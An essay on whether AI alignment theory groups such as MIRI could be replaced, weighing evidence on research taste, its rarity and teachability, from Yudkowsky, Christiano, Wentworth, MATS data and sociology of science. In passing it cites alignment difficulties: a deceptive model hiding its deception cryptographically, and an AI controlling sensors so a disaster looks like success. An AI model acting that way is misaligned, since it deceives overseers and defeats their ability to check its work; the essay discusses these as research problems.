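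Argument can also test an idea quickly. For example, one researcher proposes a way to keep a powerful AI under control, and a colleague describes a situation in which it fails. Chess gives some reason to think that people with less taste can take part in such tests. Kahneman and Klein report that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters could not find by themselves but could understand once someone led them through the reasoning. If theory works the same way, a funder or a student could check some judgements they could never have made.

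But chess players can follow a line of moves to a position that they all agree is winning. An argument about a very capable AI usually ends in a claim about how it would behave, and people have to judge that claim by untested intuitions. Critics can also build an impressive record too easily. While no proposal has solved the whole problem, someone who rejects every proposal will be right every time, even if they couldn't recognise a good one. Breaking proposals is therefore decent practice at abandoning a line of work, but being good at it is poor evidence that someone knows which line to start.

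Some theorists may have brought their taste from mathematics, physics or computer science, where feedback is better. John Wentworth seems to assume something like this in his view that the field could find capable people among physicists. Kahneman and Klein give reasons for caution. They think professionals normally have expertise in some of their tasks and lack it in others, and they call such expertise "fractionated". Auditors who are good with hard figures may be much worse at spotting fraud. Financial analysts may be able to judge how well a company will do, but not whether its shares are underpriced. Neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the expertise ends.

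On this view, some parts of taste should carry over better than others. A logician's sense of which definitions are natural should remain reliable in agent foundations, because choosing definitions there is nearly the same task. Her sense of which results matter for alignment is more doubtful, since she would not have learned it from logic.

Neighbouring fields could also supply outside judges. Polanyi pointed out that every scientist understands only a tiny part of science but can usually judge work a little beyond her own speciality. He argued that these overlapping areas form chains that keep standards roughly uniform from astronomy to medicine. Logicians, decision theorists and machine-learning researchers could each assess the part of agent foundations closest to them. MIRI's lack of endorsements from leading decision theorists in 2016 suggests that its link to decision theory was weak.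 The work may still have been good, and Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original research for a time.

Even with every link in place, a decision theorist could judge only whether a puzzle matters to decision theory. The argument that a group is irreplaceable depends much more on whether the puzzle matters for aligning AI. People can come closest to practising that second judgement by working on existing AI models, but Altair thinks those models do not display what he is trying to understand.

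## Whether only a few people have the required taste

The argument about replaceability holds only if good taste exists and is rare. If several hundred people could choose questions about agency as skillfully as MIRI's team did, a funder could hire some of them whenever the team stopped.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the necessary ability is so rare that he knows of no one but himself who has it. He explains this in points 38 to 41 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 essay on MIRI's website, where he also complains that the field lacks a "recognition function" for telling real progress from apparent progress.

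He says he worked out the dangers of AI without anybody persuading him, and finds it hard to expect much from people who had to wait for a persuasive argument. He cannot fully explain what he did differently, but guesses it has to do with "security mindset", roughly the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, and with being able to work in a chaotic field. In the discussion that followed, he softened his claim about working it out unpersuaded a little, since several earlier writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, had told him that the subject was important.

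Yudkowsky argues that paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each would not solve the shortage, for three reasons. They made their names in fields where anyone can quickly see which results are good, and they may do worse without that feedback. They also chose fields where their talent would be visible, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. Finally, they probably lack the "mysterious gears" because hardly anyone has them. The first reason fits Kahneman and Klein's view that expertise in one task often doesn't carry over to another. The third depends on the ability being rare, so it isn't evidence of rarity.

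Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading are more likely to contribute than a random stranger. He would also have a little more hope if funders separated the promise of large rewards for anyone who produces good work from advance payments to people who might produce it later. But somebody would still have to recognise the good work, and he says funders cannot do this without him.

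In point 41, Yudkowsky's test for a core alignment researcher is whether the person could have written the essay from scratch without prompting. Reading it and agreeing is not enough. He expects that parts of his analysis are wrong, and he thinks that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. He left the list unwritten for about five years and nobody else published one, which he takes as a sign that nobody else could. He allows that somebody may have known everything in the essay but never tried to write it because they could not write clearly, though he is not hopeful that this person exists.

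### From "nobody wrote it" to "nobody could"

Bad writing is only one of many reasons why an able person might stay silent. Suppose that *N* people could write the list, and that each has a chance *w* of actually doing so within the five years. The chance that none of them does is

(1 − *w*)^*N*

If there are 20 such people and each has a 20% chance of writing the list, the probability that none of them writes it is 0.012. The absence of a list would then be strong evidence that these people do not exist. If each has a 2% chance, the probability that none of them writes it is 0.668. Someone who started with even odds between 20 able people and none would end up only 60% confident that there were none.

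Yudkowsky is the one person who certainly could write the list, and his history suggests that *w* is low. He reports in the preamble that he had failed several times to write a well-organised version, and he had put the job off for years because he had other things to do. An able person with less interest in persuading the public would have had even less reason to write it.

Other people had also published much of the content in pieces. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, called Yudkowsky's complaint unfair because any two surveys of a subject will pick different points. He went through the essay's numbered points and, leaving aside replies to particular bad plans, matched the technical ideas to earlier work by himself, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant. To check his matches, he picked three points at random and compared the passages. One reader mostly accepted two of the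 matches but thought the third passage missed Yudkowsky's point about training AI to imitate human thought.

Another reader took Yudkowsky's real complaint to be that nobody else was discovering new items for the list. Yudkowsky invited Hubinger to add some, and Hubinger offered two. One was that nobody can verify that a finished AI model is safe without access to its training process, however good their tools for looking inside it, because a deceptive model might use cryptography to hide its deception. Yudkowsky replied that he had been trying to list more central difficulties. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes his test circular, because someone has to judge which difficulties are central, and judging this well is a large part of the ability he wants to detect.

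Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied to point 41 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks Yudkowsky's essay is mostly rhetoric or teaching, so other researchers had no special reason to prioritize writing one. In his view, the ideas it treats as important reflect Yudkowsky's own interests, and its main achievement is collecting points that people had made before. He also thinks researchers are making more careful arguments about more important difficulties elsewhere.

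Christiano's example is ARC's report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to tell people what it knows when they can't check. He counts at least ten difficulties in the report of the same type and severity as the roughly 20 technical difficulties in *AGI Ruin*. About half of them overlap with Yudkowsky's. He thinks the other half are, if anything, more important, because they bear on realistic strategies for alignment. For example, an AI that learns from human judgements will eventually learn to copy human errors, and an AI that controls the sensors can make a disaster look like a success.

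Christiano was praising his own organisation's report, and he too was using his own taste to decide what was important. But even for a reader who ignores the ranking, his example shows that a second group had written down a comparable set of difficulties for its own purposes. It doesn't show that the group discovered them independently, since Christiano mentions earlier conversations with Yudkowsky, who has joked that much of the field is himself in disguise.

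The discussion below *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* includes a small example of somebody staying silent for reasons other than inability. One reader had privately written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* when it came out, many of which matched Christiano's, but mentioned it publicly only after Christiano had published his own. Yudkowsky asked why the list had been private, and whether people were afraid to express disagreement until Christiano did. The same reader objected to the idea that only people who discovered the problem by themselves can make progress on it, since nobody expects this of people who work on climate change.

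Some readers asked Yudkowsky why he had not challenged others to write such a list. He did set a challenge in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, though he said that he did not really believe in such tests and would fail many that other people might design around something they found easy. The task was to list principles for a "corrigible" AI, roughly one that does not resist being corrected or switched off. Several people posted lists that took them between 40 minutes and about three hours. One reader found the researcher Jan Kulveit's answer useful enough to expand into a separate post, *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*. Christiano thought the exercise was not very useful and instead wrote about why corrigibility might be a natural category. He guessed that the outcome would come down to taste, because people would disagree about which ideas were interesting, and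 said he saw the claim about *AGI Ruin* in a similar way.

The challenge shows that several people will write such lists when asked, but not whether they would have done so unprompted. Nobody can pass the original test any more, since every new researcher can read the essay.

Christiano suggests prediction as another way to demonstrate unusual insight. If two decades of thinking have given Yudkowsky good intuitions about AI, he should make better predictions than people without them. Christiano doubts that he can, noting that Yudkowsky wrongly bet against physicists on the existence of the Higgs boson. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, commenters argue about how the forecasts have turned out. One says that Yudkowsky is surrounded by people who predicted the course of AI quite precisely. Another replies that this is mostly Christiano, that the gap between the two men is not huge, and that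 Christiano has also made mistakes. A third says that several people shared Christiano's predictions at the time. On this evidence, Yudkowsky does not stand out as a forecaster. But forecasting the pace of AI is a different task from choosing a question in agent foundations, so his record is only weak evidence of his taste.

The two men agree more than this suggests. Christiano thinks that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems, and that relatively few people are effectively focused on the most important technical problems. He also points out that researchers in other fields often pick problems barely out of reach, whereas people chose alignment because it is important, and nobody made sure that it was soluble. But this doesn't show that only a few people could work on the right problems.

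### Mathematical tools or years of confusion

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) describes how such a shortage could arise even if the ability were fairly common. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves to work on governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He gets some small but tangible results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. After this has happened many times, most of the people left in the field are like Bob.

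Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He notes that the selection would work the same way if the easy problems happened to be the right ones. He thinks individuals also flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, reaches the hard core of a problem and sees no way to begin. Within seconds she turns back to something easier, and she justifies the switch afterwards.

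Alice seems to have rather good taste, since she chose what Wentworth considers the better problem and realised that she was stuck. But she had no way to start, and Wentworth thinks physicists are more likely to have one. He explained in the discussion that he was thinking mainly of how much applied mathematics they know, although he considers raw intelligence necessary too. Someone with many mathematical tools is more likely to notice that a new problem resembles a familiar one, and to borrow a method that worked there.

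Another participant doubts that the hard parts of alignment are difficult in this way. They think the work requires good independent judgement, the ability to invent new concepts and connect details to the larger structure, and, above all, a willingness to stay confused for a very long time. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of relativity to the special theory, and nearly gave up several times. The participant suspects that a researcher almost has to be obsessed to persist, because every social and financial pressure pushes them to stop.

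A combination like this could be much rarer than any of its parts. If someone needs five unrelated qualities, and one person in ten has each, then only one person in 100,000 has all five. The qualities probably are related, since curiosity might produce both independence and persistence. That would make the combination more common, though nobody has measured how common it is.

One sceptic finds this account appealing but has seen people of this kind do promising work only when they were also visibly very clever. The sceptic also worries about survivorship bias. People remember Einstein's obsession because he was right, and they forget those who were equally obsessed with a mistake. The picture of the lone genius may also be misleading, since, as another commenter points out, Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500.

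One organiser tried recruiting for brilliance by inviting medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students from the École normale supérieure in Paris to an event about corrigibility, and reports that the approach did not work. The same person thinks that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, while at OpenAI, mostly applied techniques from his previous field to a convenient problem. These are one person's impressions, and an event cannot show what the participants might have done given ten years. Still, they are weak evidence against Wentworth's remark that physicists who understand the hard problems tend to see footholds immediately.

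How much a closure would harm the field depends considerably on whether only a few people have the required taste. If Wentworth is right, the field could look for replacements among physicists. If the main requirement is a rare kind of obsession, recruiting would be very hard. However, people obsessed enough to work for years without reward or recognition might well keep going after their employer closes, as long as they could afford to.

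Two later reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* disagree about how much it explains. One thinks Wentworth is wrong about some checkable facts, such as the technical background of the researchers in one large training programme, and reads most of the post as a complaint that the average researcher doesn't share his taste for physics-style approaches. The other finds much of it insightful, including its descriptions of streetlighting and flinching, but thinks people with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without attacking the central problem directly.

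Wentworth had singled out the participants at ILIAD, a theory conference, as people who were making real progress. Even one of the conference's organisers disagreed with his view of other alignment research, replying that wholesale dismissals of it seemed silly and that research on debate and oversight was vitally important.

### What a funder could find out

A funder has to decide whom to believe in disputes like these. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project reviewed five of MIRI's papers on agent foundations with the help of seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers. It concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work. It called this conclusion "particularly tentative", and some of the advisers thought versions of the research could be quite valuable.

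MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style, but in 2017 the head of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work mostly rejected the idea that the academics had misunderstood it for these reasons. The reviewers had generally described the papers' questions and aims accurately, and some had found one paper novel and impressive. He thought people who were merely put off by the style would have written less careful reviews.

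He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build the first advanced AI systems safely, if it matured and there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research that might make this work unnecessary. Much of his remaining hope depended on advanced AI being quite unlike the machine learning of the time. AI has since advanced mainly through larger neural networks, which is closer to the case where he expected agent foundations to help least.

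He and his colleagues had also spent over 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for the research, but no version seemed to them both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views. He fell back on the simple argument that if the designers of an advanced AI do not understand how it should reason, they will make mistakes, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic. The effort did not help him tell whether MIRI's researchers had good reasons that they could not put into words or had no good reasons.

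His judgment of MIRI's decision theory depended heavily on finding the right insiders. Few professional philosophers supported the work, but he was fairly sure that it was a very significant step forward, mostly because of the opinions of a very small number who had studied it seriously. He attributed its lack of supporters to social factors and poor communication. He had found no such group of experts for the rest of agent foundations, so he counted the lack of supporters against it. He trusted his technical advisers' verdict partly because he thought it came from their research taste, but an outsider who consults experts about taste still needs some way to choose them.

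Specialists can overlook important work even in fields with much better feedback. An AI researcher commenting on Wentworth's post recalls that many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and that hardly anyone noticed the paper on "scaling laws" for such models when it appeared. Within a few years, the success of larger models showed that this work was important. Unfavourable reviews of agent foundations are therefore weak evidence that the team lacked taste, but no comparable success has shown those reviews to be wrong.

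### A taste test for applicants

In 2026, MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with mentors in AI safety, tried to measure taste directly. Applicants evaluated a hypothetical research direction in a scenario involving nanobots. The test was optional, and 393 applicants for empirical research took it. MATS's unsigned analysis, *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, compares their scores with whether a mentor then put them on a ranked list of candidates.

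It measures the match by the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked scored higher than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, with a tie counting as half. A test no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The taste test had an AUC of 0.634, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.570 to 0.694. For the same people, a general score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills had an AUC of 0.624.

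| Grade on the taste test | Applicants | Number whom mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| Disqualifying use of AI tools | 24 | 3 (12%) |

Mentors ranked applicants with the top grade about four times as often as applicants with the bottom grade. But 77 of the 103 applicants they ranked did not have the top grade, so a programme that admitted only applicants with that grade would have turned away most of the people its mentors wanted.

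The taste test and the general score were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.03). If the test measured only general ability, the two scores should have risen and fallen together. Since it also predicted the mentors' choices, it seems to have picked up a little of something else that mentors value. Assuming bell-shaped scores that are independent within each group, combining the two would raise the AUC to about 0.68, which is still modest.

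Some details of the data make the figure hard to interpret. The 24 people whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools scored 64.2 on average, about the same as the 64.4 average for the top grade, but mentors ranked only three of them. Including them probably makes the test look less accurate than it is for honest applicants. But MATS concludes that mentors looked past these high scores, which suggests that mentors could see the results. If so, scores may match rankings partly because mentors relied on the test. The people who took the test were also stronger to begin with. Mentors ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the applicants who did not take it.

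The more basic limitation is that the test was compared with mentors' choices rather than with research results. If the mentors had poor taste, a test that agreed with them perfectly would select people who shared it. These mentors were also choosing people to run experiments on AI models, where feedback is much better than in agent foundations. The grades also don't show how rare taste is, because the share of test-takers who exceeded expectations, 14%, depends on where the graders set those expectations. MATS could learn more by following the applicants for several years, including those it rejected, and comparing their scores with what they achieve. For theorists, this would require some agreement about what counts as an achievement.

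### Recognition by rivals

Even researchers in the same speciality rarely agree about one another's work in this field. One person in the field remarked that most people who do MIRI-style research think most of the others are going about it all wrong. Another researcher has had the same experience on the forum where much of this work appears, but much less with academic papers. He partly blames the forum for rewarding criticism of other people's approaches more than proposals of new ones.

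Their criticism of each other may be quite accurate. Suppose ten researchers have ten rival approaches, exactly one of which is right, and each researcher believes in their own approach and rejects the other nine. Of their 90 judgements about each other's work, 81 (90%) are correct, but only one of their ten judgements about their own work is. A funder who asked each of them about the others would get nine votes against every approach, including the right one.

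Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, finds a better test in Kuhn, who held that a paradigm wins because it solves a few problems the field already considers acute more successfully than its competitors do. Kwa concludes that researchers in a preparadigmatic field should find out which problems their rivals think are important, and then solve some of them in their own way. He disagrees with Wentworth's advice that they put most of their effort into explaining their perspective to everyone else. He lists five researchers as examples of people with different approaches, including Nate Soares, Christiano and Jan Leike.

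Franklin's theory of electricity fits this description. According to Kuhn, the best argument for it was that it explained the Leyden jar. Other investigators could recognise this success without sharing the taste that had led Franklin to it. Christiano gives a general reason to expect this. Writing about proposals from AI systems, he says that checking research is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that the field's rival groups agree only on problems that miss the point, so solving one would prove little. He may be right, but if so, outsiders cannot tell his judgement from that of a confident person who is mistaken.

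Part of MIRI's work won recognition of this kind. MIRI had also proposed research on corrigibility and on how to specify human values, and Open Philanthropy's head of technical AI safety noted in 2017 that these topics had attracted much more interest from AI researchers than agent foundations had. People at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on them, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made value alignment central to his research. This is some of the better evidence that people at MIRI could choose good questions, because researchers with different backgrounds came to think the same questions were worth studying.

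It is also the part of MIRI's work that others could most easily have continued without MIRI. When rivals recognise a question as important, that is evidence that whoever chose it has good taste, but some rivals also start working on it, which makes the original group easier to replace. Agent foundations has had much less of this recognition. If hardly anyone is ready to take over its questions, that could be because the team saw something others missed, or because others rightly rejected the questions after considering them.

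## Whether research taste can be taught

Even a rare ability would not make a group irreplaceable if its members could teach it to others. Neel Nanda, who often mentors newcomers to research on AI models, thinks taste is mostly learned. He grants that talent matters, but he doesn't think taste is mystical or innate, and he considers it normal for new researchers to have none.

Nanda uses "taste" broadly to mean what guides every project decision that has no obvious right answer, including which odd result to follow up and which experiment would settle a question. It combines gut feeling with knowledge of the field, a sense of which problems matter, and enough conviction to survive setbacks. He warns that people usually acquire the conviction well before their intuitions are any good.

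He compares training this gut feeling to training a neural network, which starts with poor settings and improves as it sees examples. For a researcher, an example is a decision and its outcome. Whole projects produce few examples, and slowly, so he expects people to learn to choose projects well long after they learn to choose experiments.

A mentor can give a student feedback in a few minutes that might otherwise have taken months. Nanda advises a student who is choosing between two experiments to predict which one the mentor will recommend, and why, before asking. If the prediction is wrong, the student should ask for the mentor's reasoning and restate it until the mentor agrees with the summary. Students can also practise on published papers by guessing the methods and results before reading them, though journals publish mostly successes.

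Taste could plausibly pass from one person to another in this way, but the student would be learning to predict the mentor. In Nanda's field that is probably worthwhile, because experiments have corrected the mentor's judgement many times. In agent foundations, a mentor may have chosen only a handful of questions and never learned whether they were the right ones. Bad taste should be about as easy to teach as good taste, so a student could learn such a mentor's taste perfectly and be no better at choosing questions that matter.

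Nanda also says that taste from other fields often transfers poorly and can bring unhelpful habits. This counts somewhat against John Wentworth's view that alignment should recruit physicists, though Wentworth mainly wants them for their mathematics.

### Wentworth's attempts to train researchers

Wentworth began by arguing, in *The Apprentice Experiment*, for training people instead of searching for them. He points out that the number of candidates an employer must examine grows exponentially with the number of skills it wants. If five skills are unrelated, as in the earlier example, there can be only one person in 100,000 who has them all. Teaching five skills should take at most about five times as long as teaching one, provided that learning one does not make another harder. This strongly favours training, but only if every skill can be taught.

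He expected some of them to be hard to explain, because an expert may not notice using them. He thought a student could pick these up through daily contact, by watching, trying and being corrected. So he took on one apprentice, a business school teacher with a doctorate in operations research. He avoided choosing an obviously exceptional candidate because he wanted a method he could repeat. He set no measure of success in advance, but expected it to be obvious if the experiment went as well as he hoped.

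Wentworth's apprenticeship doesn't seem to have taught research taste. The apprentice was meant to practise on hard problems outside AI, but Wentworth later wrote that this practice never properly started. He thought he had given the apprentice too much freedom. They had spent a lot of time early on discussing which problems to choose, and he now believed he should have assigned the problems at first and let the apprentice choose later.

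In the summer of 2022, Wentworth tried again with a larger group in the MATS fellowship. His design, described in *MATS Models*, put people in teams of three because he thinks that is the most who can actively work on one thing together. Each team had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who wrote up the team's work and helped the others put their ideas into words. He included an experimentalist because the number of possible theories is enormous and observations help rule out most of them. He found theorists the hardest of the three to recognise, especially as many explain themselves badly.

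The exercises broke a theorist's work into pieces small enough to practise. In one of them, a student tries to turn an intuition into mathematics while a partner asks questions. Wentworth's example is planning a party. Ten people could be doing almost anything on a given night, so to get them all into one room, the host has to send them invitations with the same time and place. The general idea is that a system steering the world into a small set of states must choose actions that are consistent with one another. The student then says what kind of mathematical object each part of this claim is, and checks whether everything that can vary in the party can also vary in the formula. The partner must not suggest ideas, because they could easily replace the student's vague intuition, but should keep demanding concrete examples. In Wentworth's experience, almost nobody does this persistently enough.

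In another exercise, on choosing a question, about 15 participants listed strategies for aligning AI, then ways each would fail, then repairs, and then ways the repairs would fail. Wentworth calls this the game tree of alignment. Difficulties that recur throughout the tree are probably ones any strategy must overcome, so a newcomer could find them in days instead of spending years on something that turns out not to matter. Many participants complained that the shared document became unmanageable.

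As evidence for the method, Wentworth notes that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant took different paths to essentially the same problem, which is how to match the concepts inside an AI system with the concepts people use. Christiano reached it within months of adopting a similar method of building and breaking proposals, after years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends. This is encouraging, but Christiano is only one researcher, and a very experienced one, and Wentworth himself judged which approaches were dead ends. The three men also knew one another's work, so they may not have reached the problem independently.

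Wentworth did not know how often people should repeat the exercises or whether the skills would last. An exercise on designing experiments had depended heavily on his own comments to each group, so another teacher could not have run it from the instructions alone. The training had taken three weeks, but he thought that producing researchers with skills like his own would take closer to a year. Most of the extra time would go on technical study and serious attempts at famous unsolved problems. He had spent at least a month on each of several such problems, including the Collatz conjecture, a simply stated question about whole numbers.

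A participant in the next run describes it day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour, so the course took somewhat more than 24 hours in total. The participant enjoyed turning ideas into mathematics but could not get far with the experiments. At the end, students presented their plans and Wentworth commented on them. The participant found some of his comments interesting and thought they provided most of the session's value, but that reading many of his posts would have been as useful. That is a little surprising if taste is learned mainly through personal contact, although the participant also thought a more concrete plan would have made the session more valuable.

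Wentworth replied that many exercises had needed more time than he gave them. He also thought he had run the session on conjectures badly. Many students produced a definition without claiming that anything followed from it. A teacher can name and correct this sort of mistake, which suggests that at least some of a theorist's skill can be put into words.

In *The Plan* (2022), written that December, he estimated that the training saved participants at least three years in getting past the bad ideas that everyone has first. But his first students had finished only months earlier, so nobody could yet have observed such a saving. By *The Field of AI Alignment*, two years later, he had changed his mind and concluded that nothing could replace years of technical study.

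These two judgements are compatible. A short course might warn people away from common mistakes without giving them the mathematics to do anything better. If so, universities already provide the slow part of the training, and a field that lost its best theorists could still recruit people who had completed it. It is less clear whether those people would choose good questions without a mentor, since Wentworth never measured that separately.

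### Teaching without encouraging deference

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as tsvibt, worries that students will learn too much from their mentors. He thinks newcomers to alignment already defer to others on many important questions without noticing. This deference is most harmful when it concerns background assumptions, because these determine what a person investigates and can go unquestioned for years. He also thinks the field has not managed to state its problems well, so students can't find the right questions in earlier work and will have to work them out themselves.

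He therefore advises mentors of very motivated students to try giving advice that is firm but as abstract as possible. He compares them to a climbing coach who tells a climber to try a wider variety of methods but doesn't say where to put a foot. He thinks a mentor who tells a student to trust a particular expert on a central question is really teaching the student to trust someone or other on it, which is probably a mistake.

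Nanda and Benson-Tilsen disagree less than it seems. Nanda's exercise of predicting the mentor looks like what Benson-Tilsen fears, but Nanda wants students to understand the mentor's reasons, and Benson-Tilsen wants them to study what others have learned. They also have different fields in mind. A student can safely rely on a mentor's judgement for a while if experiments will eventually expose the mentor's mistakes, but without such a check the student may repeat those mistakes for a whole career.

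Wentworth's apprentice had the sort of freedom Benson-Tilsen recommends, and Wentworth concluded that it had been too much, at least at the beginning. This is weak evidence against Benson-Tilsen's advice, because it is a single case and he limits the advice to students who are already very active. Perhaps students need assigned problems at first and should be left alone once they are more advanced, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

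Benson-Tilsen recommends one of Wentworth's main exercises, which is to invent complete proposals for safe AI and then find how they fail. He wants newcomers to do this five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He prefers complete proposals to components, because a person working on one component can always assume that the difficulty lies in another.

He worked on the central problem for about a decade and mentored a number of people in several settings, with what he calls "unknown success". He has also suggested to about ten people that they take an ordinary job, spend five hours a week on alignment from first principles, and spend more time on it if they make progress. He does not know whether this has worked for anybody, except perhaps a few people who ended up at MIRI, including himself. He suspects that most people who try it adopt the opinions of their workplace instead.

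### Copying a laser

Sociologists of science have studied the same problem in fields where success is easier to see. The best-known study is Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), about British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had already built one, and descriptions were in print. Collins interviewed the scientists and traced who had learned what from whom.

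He found nobody who had built a working laser from published information alone, or with help only from a go-between who had never built one. The successful laboratories had been in contact with people who had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or the movement of staff, and some laboratories failed even with such contact. One requirement was that certain electrical leads be short. Some builders had kept them short by copying the layout of an existing machine, without realising that this was why theirs worked, so they could not have explained it in a paper.

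The study has no effect size in the usual sense. It covers few laboratories, and the ones with good contacts may have been better in other ways. It is still good evidence that a skill can pass between people even when neither can describe it, which is what Wentworth hoped an apprenticeship would achieve. It also suggests that when a research group has closed, its papers are a poor substitute for its members. Others can still learn from members who stay in the field, but if they all leave, some of what they know may be lost however much they have published.

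The go-betweens make the comparison less favourable to alignment theory. They presumably knew a lot about the laser, but they had never made one work. Every mentor in alignment theory is in the same position, because nobody has yet aligned an AI system far more capable than people. Agent foundations researchers have done other things, such as turning a vague idea into a theorem, and Collins's findings give some reason to think they can pass those skills on. The findings don't give the same reason to think they can pass on a sense of which theorems will help with alignment, because none of them has yet seen a theorem do so.

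A laboratory that had misunderstood its informant also found out when it switched the laser on and it didn't work, and could then telephone to ask what was wrong. A student of agent foundations, by contrast, may never find out that they have misunderstood a mentor's taste.

### Prizewinning mentors and the students they attract

*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) covers nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published about 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. It uses academic family trees, which record who trained whom.

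Famous mentors attract able students, so simply comparing their students with other mentors' students would not show whether the mentors had taught them anything. Ma and colleagues therefore grouped mentors who had similar records and reputations and whose students had similar prospects. Some of these mentors later won a major scientific prize. The idea is that the future winners already had an unusual ability to produce celebrated research, and that their students could learn from this ability before the prize made it visible to everyone else.

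Students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely as matched students of other mentors to win a prize, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field. They were also more likely to pioneer their own research topics. The most successful students worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors, which fits Benson-Tilsen's view that a good mentor's most valuable lesson is something other than a list of questions.

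Matching removes only the differences that show up in the data. A future prizewinner might also be better at spotting talent that no record shows, or talented students might sense something special about that mentor. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that students with good taste are ten times as likely as others to win a prize, and that mentors have no effect at all. If 30% of a future prizewinner's students have good taste, and 10% of the other mentor's students do, the ratio of their success rates is

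(0.3 × 10 + 0.7) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9) = 3.7 / 1.9 ≈ 1.9

So selection alone could nearly double the students' success. Teaching could produce the same ratio of 1.9 if 10% of each mentor's students began with good taste and the future prizewinner taught it to another 20%, so we cannot tell the two cases apart from prize records. Selection alone could explain a fourfold difference only if it were very strong, with about 73% of the future prizewinner's students already having good taste. Some of the effect is therefore probably real influence, but that influence need not be the teaching of taste, because a mentor also provides introductions, good equipment and nominations for prizes.

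Suppose, generously, that the whole effect comes from teaching and that teaching raises a researcher's yearly chance of finding a result by the same factor. In the earlier model, after five researchers left, the remaining 15 had a combined rate of 0.02 and a 0.181 chance of finding the result within ten years. Good mentoring would raise that chance to 0.330 if it doubled their rate and to 0.551 if it quadrupled it, compared with 0.865 before the five left. Teaching on this scale would recover a good part of the loss but not all of it, and the five would have to do the teaching before they left. The real gain would probably be smaller, because prizes go to extreme achievements, and a small rise in general ability can greatly increase the number of those.

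### What participants say about their own progress

Programmes for alignment researchers have mostly relied on participants' own reports, which are easier to collect than other evidence. AFFINE, a new programme for alignment theory, held its first seminar at Hostačov, near Prague, in 2026. Its call for applications, *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, gave the dates as 28 April to 28 May and promised newcomers a deep understanding of large parts of the problem.

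*AFFINE a retrospective* reports that the event's organisers asked participants for no output because they think most training programmes push people towards easy questions by expecting results within months. The thirty participants impressed the organisers at once but were hard to steer. At first they still expected to be judged on what they produced, and they tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them directly that they were there for ambitious theory and that nobody expected real progress in a month. About halfway through, the organisers also paused the whole event to warn that people were focusing too much on visible results.

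Good mentors are scarce, so participants did much of the teaching. They used an app to list topics they could explain and to book sessions with each other. The organisers believed that teaching a topic makes a person rethink it, and that having a single mentor might discourage independence. Mentors, including Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, also gave talks and individual advice. The organisers concluded that next time they should schedule less and leave more time for people to stand around a whiteboard and think.

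A month after the seminar, participants rated its impact on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10 on average. They gave 8 out of 10 for its long-term effect on their productivity, and 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend it. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people from the seminar. The organisers attach little importance to these numbers, and say they cannot measure their main goal, which was for people to think freely.

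These are good ratings for a first attempt, and they show that participants valued the month and felt that it had changed their thinking. They do not show whether that thinking improved, since someone who had adopted a persuasive but mistaken picture of alignment could also report a large impact. Participants had applied to spend a month on this subject, and some might have changed their minds as much by reading and talking with friends. Without a similar group that did not attend, nobody can say how much of the 8.6 was due to the seminar. Nor could anyone know after a month how the seminar would affect productivity in the long term.

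*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a cohort of 63 people with 20 mentors. MATS asked participants to estimate on ten-point scales how much they had improved, including in research taste.

| Quality | Average self-rated gain |
|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge | 1.93 |
| Depth of technical skill | 1.53 |
| Research taste | 1.35 |
| Working out how research would reduce risk | 1.25 |

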